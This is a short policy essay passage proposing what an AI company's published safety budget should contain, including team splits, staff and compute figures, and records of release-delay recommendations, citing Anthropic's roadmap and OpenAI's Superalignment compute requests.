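Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* separates security, safeguards, alignment and policy, which would be a good start for a published budget. The safeguards part would need to be split into account enforcement, investigations and the classifiers that check live traffic. Each part would need yearly figures for staff and computing power, with computing for live checks listed separately from computing for experiments. Teams that work on both misuse and misalignment could estimate how they divide their time.

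The company would also have to publish what each team requested and where transferred staff came from. To compare authority, it would help to know how often each team recommended delaying a release and how often managers agreed. Much of this data probably exists already. OpenAI's managers reviewed computing budgets every quarter and turned down Superalignment's requests for extra computing power one by one, so they should be able to tell how much the team asked for and who got the chips instead.
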